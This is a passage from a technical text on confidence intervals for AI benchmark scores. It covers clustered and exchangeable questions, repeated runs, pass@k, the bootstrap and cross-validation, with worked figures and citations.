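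For small samples with some disagreements, it is less clear which interval is best. Bowyer and colleagues found that the non-Bayesian intervals they tested contained the true difference too rarely, and they recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before applying the normal formula. In simulations with up to 100 questions, its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions. Neither method has a finite-sample guarantee. With 25 wins each in 500 questions, Bonett–Price also gives ±2.8 points, and with no disagreements it gives ±0.6.

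## What happens when the questions are correlated?

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, but only 50 are distinct, each appearing ten times. A model that answers every copy the same way gets the same score on the 500 as on the 50, so the copies add no information. But using n = 500 instead of n = 50 in Hoeffding's formula shrinks the half-width from 19.2 points to 6.1. If the population score is 80%, the interval of ±6.1 points misses it 21% of the time.

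This does not contradict the theorem, because the grades on copies are not independent. Without independence, even an unlimited number of questions may not be enough, because an average of dependent quantities may never converge to its expected value (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025).

Few benchmarks repeat a question exactly, but many contain clusters, which are sets of questions that share a source. A reading test asks several questions about one passage, and a maths benchmark may fill one template with different names and numbers. A hard passage lowers the chance of a right answer on every question about it, so the grades on those questions tend to be low together.

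Clusters matter for the population score because another evaluation would draw different passages. The passages stay the same for the fixed-question score, so the grades are independent as long as the runs are independent.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the grades on two questions from the same cluster. Suppose that n questions come in clusters of m, that every grade has variance σ², and that different clusters are independent. Each question shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and each of those pairs has covariance ρσ². The general formula for the variance of an average then gives

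Var(X̄) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, is 1 when the grades are uncorrelated and m when every cluster consists of copies of a single question.

Suppose the 500 questions in the running example form 50 clusters of ten. The table shows the resulting normal half-width and how often Hoeffding's ±6.1-point interval would contain the population score if the measured score were normally distributed.

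| Intraclass correlation ρ | Design effect | Normal half-width | Coverage of ±6.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 points | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 points | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 6.7 points | 92% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.2 points | 85% |

At ρ = 0.3, Hoeffding's interval is too narrow, although it is much too wide when questions are independent. At 80% accuracy, its half-width is 1.7 times the normal one, which is enough to cover a design effect of up to 3. In clusters of ten, a design effect of 3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

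Adding more questions to the same clusters makes Hoeffding's interval less reliable, because the interval keeps narrowing while the variance of the score cannot fall below ρσ²/k, where k is the number of clusters. If each of the 50 clusters grew to 100 questions, the normal half-width would only fall from 6.7 to 6.1 points. Hoeffding's formula, with n = 5,000, would give ±1.9 points, and that interval would contain the population score only 46% of the time.

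When clusters differ in size, m has to be the size-weighted mean, Σmⱼ²/Σmⱼ, where mⱼ is the size of cluster j, because large clusters contribute more pairs of questions. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, warns that the ordinary mean understates the variance when the correlation is positive. Suppose one passage has 140 of the 500 questions and 40 other passages have nine each. The ordinary mean size is 12.2, which gives a design effect of 4.4 at ρ = 0.3. The size-weighted mean is 45.7, which gives the correct design effect of 14.4.

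### Intervals that stay valid

The simplest fix is to average the grades within each cluster and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 50 cluster means. Each mean lies between 0 and 1, and the means are independent if the clusters are. The half-width is √(ln(40)/100), or 19.2 points. This interval is valid for any dependence within the clusters, so the evaluator does not need to know ρ. However, the 500 questions count as only 50, so the interval is as wide as if all the questions in a cluster were copies of one question.

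Chebyshev's inequality offers another repair, because its proof already allows for covariances. With the worst-case variance and ρ = 0.3, the half-width is

√(0.25 × 3.7/(500 × 0.05)) = 0.192,

which is also 19.2 points. This version needs an upper limit on ρ. Without one, the evaluator has to assume ρ = 1, and the half-width becomes 31.6 points.

For clusters of unequal size, the weighted version of Hoeffding's inequality applies, with each cluster weighted by its share of the questions. The guarantee is the same as for n²/Σmⱼ² equal clusters. In the example with one passage of 140 questions, the 41 passages give the same guarantee as 11 equal ones, and the half-width is 41 points.

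Clusters can overlap, as when a question shares a passage with some questions and a template with others. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) reviews Janson's 2004 theorem for such cases. We connect each pair of questions that may depend on each other, then divide the questions into groups so that no two questions in the same group are connected. If χ groups are enough, Hoeffding's inequality holds with n/χ in place of n. For 50 separate clusters of ten, we can form ten groups, each with one question from every cluster, and the half-width is again 19.2 points. If each question shares a passage with up to nine others and a template with up to four others, 14 groups are always enough, and the half-width is 22.7 points.

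Some evaluators already work with cluster means. *Please Reach Out* (2026) examines whether language models refer people to professional support after they disclose mental health problems. Its prompts rephrase each item of two depression and anxiety questionnaires five times, so the paper averages the results within 42 symptom groups and calculates its standard errors from those averages. It describes this method as conservative, on the grounds that the method assumes a correlation of 1 within each group. But the resulting standard error depends on the actual correlation, because the group averages vary less when results within a group are less correlated. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 42 averages, would be conservative in that sense, with a half-width of 21 points for a rate.

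### Why an effective sample size gives no guarantee

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, and it gives the number of independent questions that would produce the same variance. In the running example it is 500/3.7, or 135. Putting 135 into Hoeffding's formula gives ±11.7 points, much narrower than the interval from either repair, but no theorem supports this substitution. Noonan calls such an effective sample size "not an exact replacement for the sample size in a coverage guarantee".

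Two sets of grades with the same variance can have very different chances of a large miss. Suppose, adapting an example from Lin and colleagues, that faulty grading software marks all 500 answers right with probability 5% and all of them wrong with probability 5%. Otherwise the grades are independent fair coin tosses. The expected score is 50%, and any two grades have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 50.9 and the effective sample size is 9.8, for which Hoeffding's formula gives ±43 points. But the measured score misses by 50 points with probability 10%, twice the allowed 5%. Chebyshev's inequality with the covariances gives ±71 points, which is valid but useless because the score can't miss by more than 50.

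Applying Bernstein's inequality to the cluster means shows what is missing. A cluster mean has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, so with the worst-case σ² the half-width for k clusters is

√(ln(2/δ) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(2n)) + ln(2/δ)/(3k).

The first term equals Hoeffding's half-width at the effective sample size. The second term covers rare, large deviations of whole clusters. With 50 clusters, the second term adds 2.5 points, for a total of ±14.1 points, which is valid if ρ is known to be at most 0.3. With a single cluster, as in the faulty software example, it adds 123 points.

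| Method, 50 clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.3 | Half-width | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, ignoring clusters | 6.1 points | No |
| Normal, with the design effect | 6.7 points | No |
| Hoeffding, effective sample size of 135 | 11.7 points | No |
| Bernstein on cluster means | 14.1 points | If ρ is at most 0.3 |
| Chebyshev, with the covariances | 19.2 points | If ρ is at most 0.3 |
| Hoeffding on cluster means | 19.2 points | Yes, for any ρ |

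The substitution is also unreliable in exact binomial calculations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes it as a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model instead, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts is 4.9%. If the prompts form 30 clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1, the chance is 12% under the beta-binomial model, but 20% when calculated from the effective sample size of 158. The heuristic is too cautious here, whereas it was not cautious enough with the faulty software.

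An evaluator who does not trust the beta-binomial model can still get a guaranteed limit from the 30 families. If the harm rate is p, each family contains at least one harmful answer with probability at least p, so the probability that all 30 families have no harmful answers is at most (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 9.5%, compared with 1.0% if all 300 prompts were independent.

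Effective sample size also differs between metrics on the same data set. In Noonan's analysis of a collection of documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating what fraction of documents scored below the median, but 621 for the 95th percentile. Noonan also scored the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark, with a model that rates how likely each question is to have no answer. Within the same paragraph, the scores had an estimated correlation of about zero, but whether a score was in the top tenth had a correlation of 0.064. A correlation estimated for average marks may therefore be wrong for a pass rate on the same questions.

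### How strongly real questions are correlated

Miller published an early measurement in 2024, using Anthropic models on three benchmarks with natural clusters. DROP and RACE-H ask questions about passages of text, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the clustered standard error adds to the ordinary variance the product of their deviations from the measured score, divided by n².

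| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 |

Every MGSM cluster has ten questions, so we can solve for the correlation, which is 0.28. The running example's ρ = 0.3 is therefore realistic for translations of one problem. On DROP, Hoeffding's half-width would be 1.4 points if we treated the 9,622 questions as independent, which is barely more than one clustered standard error. Under a normal approximation, that interval would contain the population score only about 70% of the time.

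Miller concludes that the confidence intervals published for the Llama 3 models on reading comprehension were probably too narrow. The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, so it works well with hundreds of passages but poorly with a handful.

### One hundred problems from ten templates

In November 2026, Qiu measured what happens when a fixed-size evaluation draws its problems from fewer sources. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills each template with different names and numbers. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations of each design. Every evaluation had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem.

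The first four columns of the table are Qiu's results for the average success rate of a single attempt. The last column applies a normal approximation to Hoeffding's half-width for 100 questions, which is 13.6 points.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of template bootstrap | Coverage of ±13.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% | over 99.9% |
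| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% | 96% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% | 86% |

The ordinary intervals had nearly the same width in all four designs, because their formula depends only on the number of problems and the spread of the grades. In the ten-template design, they missed the true score about half the time. Hoeffding's interval is twice as wide, but its coverage would also be well below 95%. Applying the inequality to the ten template means gives a valid interval, but its half-width of 43 points is too wide to be of much use.

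Templates matter this much because they account for about three quarters of the variance in success rates between problems. If a model can solve one version of a problem, it can usually solve the others.

The clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the 12 software projects are the clusters. Qiu found that differences between projects explained a median of only 3.4% of the variance in the public results of 129 coding systems. The standard deviation of a score was 7.1 points on 40 random tasks and 9.0 points on 20 tasks from each of two projects. Choosing projects with equal probability also biased the score by 3 to 4 points, because the projects differ greatly in size. Hoeffding's half-width for 40 tasks is 21.5 points, which happens to be wide enough that the interval would still contain the full-benchmark score about 97% of the time, despite the clustering and the bias.

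The cluster bootstrap, a common way to handle clustering, repeatedly resamples whole clusters and recalculates the score. With few clusters, it underestimates how much clusters vary. On SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are projects, its coverage was 91% with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one project it was zero, because every resample is identical.

Qiu therefore estimates the correlation from other data. On GSM-Symbolic, pilot results from templates based on 15 other source problems gave ρ = 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.66, so the ordinary interval should be √7.66, or 2.8, times as wide. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs. On SWE-bench Verified, using the results of ten earlier systems gave 94% to 95% coverage for other systems. These rates were observed on particular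 data and are not guaranteed elsewhere.

Predicting the standard deviation in advance was harder. By the textbook design effect, the ten-template design should have 2.8 times the standard deviation of the hundred-template design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The hundred-template design uses a large share of the available templates, which makes its score less variable than the textbook formula implies. With a correction for this, the median prediction was 3.49. Predictions from individual pilots were off by up to 16%, and those from a pilot with only six source problems could be 38% too low.

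When planning an evaluation, it is usually better to add sources than to add problems per source. With 20 templates and ρ = 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of a single evaluation, so a pilot is worth running only if several evaluations use the estimate or if earlier results already exist.

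The method did not work for pass@16, where even the widened intervals had only 76% coverage in the ten-template design. Qiu's first analysis slightly overstated coverage, at 80%, because templates based on the same original problem appeared in both the pilot and the test data. The evidence is also limited to one model on GSM-Symbolic, and the correlation on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

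### Which groups count as clusters

Almost any grouping that predicts success produces a positive ρ, but the groups count as clusters and add uncertainty only if repeating the evaluation would draw different ones. Qiu tested this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems without source labels, by treating each combination of subject and difficulty level as a cluster. The estimated correlation was 0.40, and the design effect predicted the extra variation reasonably well when each simulated evaluation used only 12 of the 35 combinations. When every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage and needed no correction.

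*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measures how this correlation affects comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. The benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Kotawala treated each subject as a cluster and calculated the intraclass correlation of the per-question difference between two models. The median over nine pairs was only 0.001, but because the clusters are so large, the design effect was still 1.88. For the fourth- and fifth-placed models, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect 31.5. Detecting their gap of 6.6 points would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after correcting for clustering, which is more than the benchmark contains. The benchmark is too small to separate four of the nine pairs if the questions are treated as independent, and six if the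 clustering is taken into account.

The correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider population of subjects. If the goal is only to find which model is better on these 14, the subjects are fixed and their differences add no uncertainty. Kotawala also tried grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty, which left all nine pairs unresolved. That result is weak evidence about sampling error, because any new set of questions would also include easy and hard ones. Kotawala presents the whole analysis as a sensitivity test.

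### Hidden factors shared by every question

Sometimes the questions cannot be divided into independent clusters because one hidden factor affects them all. For instance, one team may have written every question in a style that suits some models better than others. The grades can still be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Grades are exchangeable if reordering the questions would not change any of their joint probabilities.

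De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable grades if the sequence could continue indefinitely and remain exchangeable. The grades then behave as if a hidden distribution, Θ, were chosen at random and each grade were drawn independently from it. This is like picking a coin at random from a bag of biased coins and tossing it 500 times. The tosses are independent given the coin, but positively correlated if we don't know which coin was picked. The covariance between any two grades is the variance of μ(Θ), the expected grade given Θ.

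The error of the measured score then has two parts:

X̄ − μ = [X̄ − μ(Θ)] + [μ(Θ) − μ].

The first is the sampling fluctuation. The grades are independent given Θ, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to this part unchanged. Gottschling and Caprio (2026), in *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables*, state the result in terms of the limit the average would approach if the same sequence continued forever. In the running example, ±6.1 points is still a valid 95% interval, but for the score on endless further questions from the same team of writers.

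The second part, the mixture fluctuation, does not shrink as the number of questions grows. Gottschling and Caprio give an example in which one coin toss determines every grade. The average is then either 0 or 1, which is 50 percentage points from its expected value of 0.5, regardless of the number of grades.

They bound the second part by its smallest and largest possible values. If every possible hidden distribution has an expected grade between μ₋ and μ₊, the measured score is unlikely to fall more than Hoeffding's half-width outside that range. For example, if μ(Θ) always lies between 30% and 70%, a score on 500 questions falls between 23.9% and 76.1% with probability at least 95%. Gottschling and Caprio acknowledge that this does not by itself give a usable confidence interval, because μ₋ and μ₊ are generally unknown.

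Lin and colleagues limit how spread out μ(Θ) is instead. They assume that the mixture fluctuation U satisfies E[e^(λU)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ, the same kind of condition that Hoeffding's lemma proves for a single grade. For an average of n grades between 0 and 1, the half-width becomes

t = √(2 ln(2/δ) × [1/(4n) + s²]).

When s = 0, this is Hoeffding's half-width. The s² term remains no matter how large n gets. But it cancels when the target is the full-benchmark score, because the subset and the full benchmark share the same hidden factor.

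A limit on spread is more informative than the extremes when extreme cases are rare. With the faulty grading software, the extremes are 0 and 100%, so they exclude no possible score. The value of s shrinks slowly as the fault becomes rarer. Even if the software fails only once in 1,000 evaluations, s must be so large to meet the condition that the half-width for 500 questions is at least 35 points.

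### The MMLU macro score

Lin and colleagues applied their bound to six open-weight models on MMLU. They used the macro score, which is the unweighted average of the 57 subject scores. Scores varied widely between subjects. Gemma 3 4B's, for example, ranged from 26.5% to 87.2%. If the 57 subjects are a sample of the subjects the benchmark might have included, this variation adds uncertainty.

Their statistical model has two levels. Within each of four domains (STEM, humanities, social science and other), each subject has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution. Given that accuracy, the grades on the subject's questions are independent. They fitted a separate beta distribution for each combination of domain and tested model. The table compares their half-widths with those from simpler calculations.

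| Method, 95% | Half-width across the six models |
|---|---|
| Normal, 14,042 independent questions | 0.7 to 0.8 points |
| Hoeffding, 14,042 independent questions | 1.15 points |
| Normal, 57 independent subjects | 2.5 to 4.4 points |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 3.3 to 5.3 points |
| Hoeffding on 57 subject means | 18.0 points |

The 1.15-point figure is for the pooled score, which weights every question equally. The macro score would need a somewhat wider interval. For both scores, the variation between subjects makes the uncertainty several times larger than it would be if the questions were independent. A simple normal interval that treats subjects as the units gives nearly the same answer as the more elaborate model.

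The beta distribution is what reduces the half-width from 18 points to about 5. For a beta distribution, Lin and colleagues use s² = 1/(4(α + β + 1)), where α and β are its two parameters. In this model 1/(α + β + 1) is also the intraclass correlation, so s² is simply ρ/4. For k equal clusters of m questions, their half-width simplifies to

t = √(ln(2/δ) × (1 + mρ)/(2n)),

which is almost what we get by putting the effective sample size into Hoeffding's formula. With 50 clusters of ten and ρ = 0.3, it gives ±12.1 points instead of ±11.7. The shortcut is therefore nearly a theorem if the success rates of the clusters follow a beta distribution with a known ρ.

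On MMLU, Lin and colleagues had to estimate the parameters from the subjects in each domain, and their intervals do not account for the error in those estimates. They checked the model by splitting each subject's questions in half at random and comparing the two sets of subject scores. The correlations within domains ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so the differences between subjects are real and stable. But as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the subjects are exchangeable or that their accuracies follow a beta distribution. College biology and college mathematics, for instance, are both in the STEM domain but call for different skills.

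## What happens when answers or data are resampled?

Grades can be dependent because the questions come in clusters, but evaluators also create dependence when they run a model several times on each question, resample the results, or use the same examples to train some models and test others. All three produce far more numbers than there are questions, and the n in Hoeffding's formula must count only the independent ones.

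### Repeated runs

Suppose a model attempts each of the 500 questions ten times. With n = 5,000, Hoeffding's formula gives a 95% interval with a half-width of 1.9 points. If the runs are independent, this interval is valid for the fixed-question score, even though the chance of a right answer differs between questions.

An interval of ±1.9 points is too narrow for the population score. The ten runs on each question form a cluster because they share one draw of the question. The independent units are the 500 questions, each with an average grade between 0 and 1, so the half-width is 6.1 points, the same as for a single run. The worst case is a model that repeats its answers on every run. If its population score is 80%, the ±1.9-point interval misses that score about 29% of the time.

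For other models, extra runs do make the measured score more precise. The law of total variance shows by how much. As before, let xᵢ be the model's expected grade on question i and σᵢ² the variance of one run's grade. With the questions fixed, the average of r independent runs on question i has variance σᵢ²/r, so the measured score has an expected variance of E[σᵢ²]/(rn). Its expected value is then (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, which varies between draws of questions with variance Var(x)/n. The total variance is the sum of the two:

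Var(X̄) = Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/(rn).

More runs shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula for AI agents. They point out that uncertainty about unseen tasks would remain even if we knew an agent's exact chance of success on every task in the benchmark. More runs also cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

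In Miller's example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second run cuts the variance per question from 1/4 to 1/6, and four runs cut it to 1/8. More runs can't bring it below Var(x), which is 1/12, a third of the single-run variance. For 500 questions, the 95% half-widths are as follows.

| Runs per question | Population score, normal | Population score, Hoeffding | Fixed-question score, normal | Fixed-question score, Hoeffding |
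|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging several runs per question does not change Hoeffding's half-width for the population score, because the range of a question's grade stays the same. Averaging does tighten a bound that uses the variance. If the evaluator knows the variance, Bernstein's inequality gives a half-width of 6.3 points with one run and 4.1 with ten.

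New questions are a better use of the budget if they cost no more than new runs. With 5,000 different questions and one run on each, Hoeffding's bound of ±1.9 points would be valid for the population score, and the half-width of the normal interval would be 1.4 points instead of 2.8.

### Errors in counting runs

In Miller's example, treating all 5,000 grades as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, half the correct value of 1.4. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each question and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages.

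This error can go unnoticed when software does the calculation. Fiedler combined human grades with a larger number of grades from an AI judge. The judge's weight came from a formula that divides a variance by the number of test rows. Entering five runs per question as separate rows would have made the result five times too small and given the judge too much weight, so Fiedler averaged the runs for each question.

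The opposite mistake is to repeat the whole benchmark and report only how much the overall score varies between runs. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for reporting confidence intervals of this kind, which leave out the variation between questions.

A handful of overall scores also gives a poor estimate of the run noise. Wang simulates five runs on 100 coin-toss questions and estimates the run variance first from the five overall scores, then from question-level results. The first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. Typical errors are about 70% of the true value for the first and 3% for the second.

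Runs may not be independent either. Wang notes that separate random seeds for generating answers act independently on each question, whereas a model's training seed affects all its answers at once. Similarly, a tool failure that lasts for a whole pass through the benchmark affects all the answers in that pass. If the ten passes are the only independent units, Hoeffding's half-width is 43 points even for the fixed-question score.

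Some evaluators set the temperature to zero to remove run noise, which Miller advises against. Suppose the model then always gives the answer it previously favoured on true-or-false questions. In Miller's example, every chance of a correct answer above one half becomes 1, and every chance below one half becomes 0. Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is as large as with one ordinary run, and repeating the runs can no longer reduce it. The expected score can also change. If the chances were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score would rise from 67% to 75%.

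When the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct option as the grade. This removes the run noise with a single call.

Repeated runs are most useful for comparing similar models on the same questions, because most of the remaining noise then usually comes from the runs. Wang compares two training methods for a coding model on SWE-bench Verified. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive training checkpoints. Hoeffding's inequality does not reflect this improvement, because its half-width for a difference stays at 12.1 points for any number of runs.

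### Pass@k

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result varies a lot. To estimate pass@k for k up to 100, Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

If c of r attempts succeed, their estimate for the problem is

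1 − C(r − c, k)/C(r, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible k-attempt groups that contain no success. The attempts in each group are independent, so the estimate is correct on average.

Putting the observed success rate c/r into the formula for independent attempts gives 1 − (1 − c/r)ᵏ, which underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem, so pass@2 is 75%. Two attempts produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula gives 0, 75% and 100% in these cases, so the average estimate is 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0, 100% and 100%, so its average is 75%.

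Two hundred attempts contain very many groups of 100, but the groups overlap and all concern one problem. Each problem therefore contributes only one independent number between 0 and 1 to an estimate for the population of problems, so n is 164. Chen and colleagues report that their model solved 70.2% of the problems with 100 attempts each. Hoeffding's half-width for that figure is 10.6 points, and more attempts per problem would not reduce it. The same applies to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which Milletarì and Kundu use to measure reliability.

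More attempts do help if the target is pass@k on these particular problems. We can put the r attempts at each problem in any order and cut them into blocks of k, discarding any left over. Each block either contains a success or doesn't, independently of the others, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n equal to the total number of blocks. Chen and colleagues' estimate is the fraction of blocks that contain a success, averaged over all possible orders.

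The averaging preserves the bound because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Hoeffding used this argument in 1963 for averages over overlapping groups. With 200 attempts and k = 100, each problem has two blocks, for a total of 328, and the half-width is 7.5 points.

Published error margins for pass@k sometimes cover only this narrower target. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates worst-case margins on HumanEval of ±5.0 points for 32 attempts with k = 16, and ±3.4 points for 128 attempts with k = 32. It concludes that two to four times k attempts give a sufficiently stable estimate. That is reasonable for run noise, but if a model always solved half the problems and never solved the rest, run noise would be zero while the normal interval for the population score would still have a half-width of 7.7 points.

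### The bootstrap

The bootstrap draws new samples from the data already collected to estimate how much a score would vary between samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes the usual procedure. From 500 graded questions, we draw 500 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and calculate their average score. We repeat this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a simple confidence interval. In the running example, this interval is about 76.4% to 83.4%, nearly the same as the normal interval.

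The 10,000 averages all lie between 0 and 1 and are independent once the data are fixed, so Hoeffding's formula applies with n = 10,000 and gives ±1.4 points. This limits only the simulation error, the distance between the mean of the 10,000 averages and their expected value. That expected value is the measured score, 80%, which the evaluator already knows. An interval of ±1.4 points around the measured score can't replace the ±6.1 interval, because it would contain the population score only about 53% of the time.

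Resampling helps us judge how accurate an estimate is. Drawing ten thousand resamples from 500 questions adds no new questions. Hesterberg stresses that resamples are centred on the observed average, however many we draw, and cannot improve the estimate.

The number of resamples affects the accuracy of the simulation. The ends of a 95% interval depend on the outer 2.5% of resamples on each side. Hesterberg calculates that we need about 15,000 resamples for a 95% chance that a simulated tail of 2.5% is correct to within a quarter of a percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 295,000, because it ignores the low variance of a rare event. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same answer.

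Resampling should match how the data arose. For the population score, we should draw whole questions and keep all the runs on each one together. Drawing individual runs from the pool of 5,000 would repeat the error of treating them as independent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) resamples whole questions for 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, with 10,000 resamples drawn within each of two groups of 60. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) also resamples questions, because its intervals are meant to show how scores would change with a different set of questions. It uses the same resampled questions at every temperature, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when it compares temperatures.

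To bootstrap the fixed-question score, we keep every question and resample its runs. This makes the standard error too small when each question has few runs. With two runs per question, it would be √(1/2), or about 0.71, times what it should be. Hesterberg encountered the same problem when a British government department wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each group.

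### Cross-validation

Researchers use cross-validation when they must both train and test a model with the same scarce data. Suppose a team has 500 labelled prompts for building a classifier that detects harmful ones. In ten-fold cross-validation, the team randomly divides the prompts into ten folds of 50. It trains a classifier on nine folds, tests it on the remaining one and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. The cross-validation score is the average of the ten fold scores.

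Each fold score is a valid holdout score, because that fold's classifier was not trained on the 50 prompts that test it. Hoeffding's half-width for that classifier's accuracy is 19.2 points. The 500 grades are not independent, so the formula with n = 500, which would give 6.1 points, does not apply to the average. Any two of the classifiers share 400 of their 450 training prompts, and each prompt that tests one classifier helps train the other nine.

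*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) proves a guarantee for cross-validation that requires no assumption about how the classifier learns. The target is the average true accuracy of the ten fold classifiers, which a team can obtain in use by picking one of them at random for each new prompt. For this target, the average squared error of the cross-validation score is never larger than that of a single holdout test on one fold, and the same is true of all higher powers of the error.

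With more than two folds but fewer folds than examples, cross-validation is strictly better than the single holdout. The proof of this stronger result also assumes that the set of possible examples is finite, that the order of the training examples doesn't matter, and that the holdout score is not always perfectly accurate.

Blum and colleagues also show that Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average over the ten folds, with n set to the size of one fold, here 50. By Jensen's inequality again, the exponential of the average error is at most the average of the ten folds' exponentials, and Hoeffding's proof bounds each of those. The team can therefore report ±19.2 points for the average. Applying the inequality to each fold separately and combining the results with the union bound would give ±24.5 points.

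The guarantee gets worse as the number of folds grows, from 8.6 points with two folds to 13.6 with five and 19.2 with ten. With one example per fold, it doesn't rule out any score. Blum and colleagues show with an example why no better guarantee is possible in that case. A classifier counts the positive examples in its training data and predicts "positive" for every input if the count is even and "negative" if it is odd. If the full data set has an even number of positives, leaving out a positive makes the count odd and leaving out a negative keeps it even, so every prediction is wrong. If the number is odd, every prediction is right. The score is therefore always 0% or 100%, although the true accuracy is 50% when half of all examples are positive.

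Progressive validation, also from Blum and colleagues, has a better guarantee. The team trains on 250 prompts, tests on the next one, adds that prompt to the training data, retrains, and repeats until no prompts are left. The grades are dependent, but Hoeffding's inequality still holds with n = 250 because each classifier is tested on a prompt it hasn't seen. The half-width is 8.6 points for the average accuracy of the 250 classifiers, which train on about 375 prompts on average. The method requires 250 rounds of training.

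### The missing variance estimate

A narrower interval for ordinary cross-validation would need an estimate of its variance. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator based on the test errors from one cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the score is

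σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n.

Here σ² is the variance of one example's test error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. As with correlated questions, even small covariances can add up to most of the variance.

The proof first shows that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of squared errors and products of pairs of errors. To match the formula for all values of σ², ω and γ, the weights on the three kinds of terms must add up to 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which makes a total of 1. But the expected value of every term also includes the square of the unknown average error, which cancels only if the weights total 0, so no unbiased estimator exists.

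Dividing the same data into new folds does not solve the problem, because the repetitions are not independent. In simulations of linear regression, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the covariances could produce a bias about as large as the variance. The theorem does not rule out estimators that work well under additional assumptions or that train more models.

### Which model does the score describe?

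Most teams use cross-validation to get a score and then train a final classifier on all the data. Blum and colleagues' guarantee does not cover that classifier, and the score may contain little information about how the classifier differs from others trained the same way.

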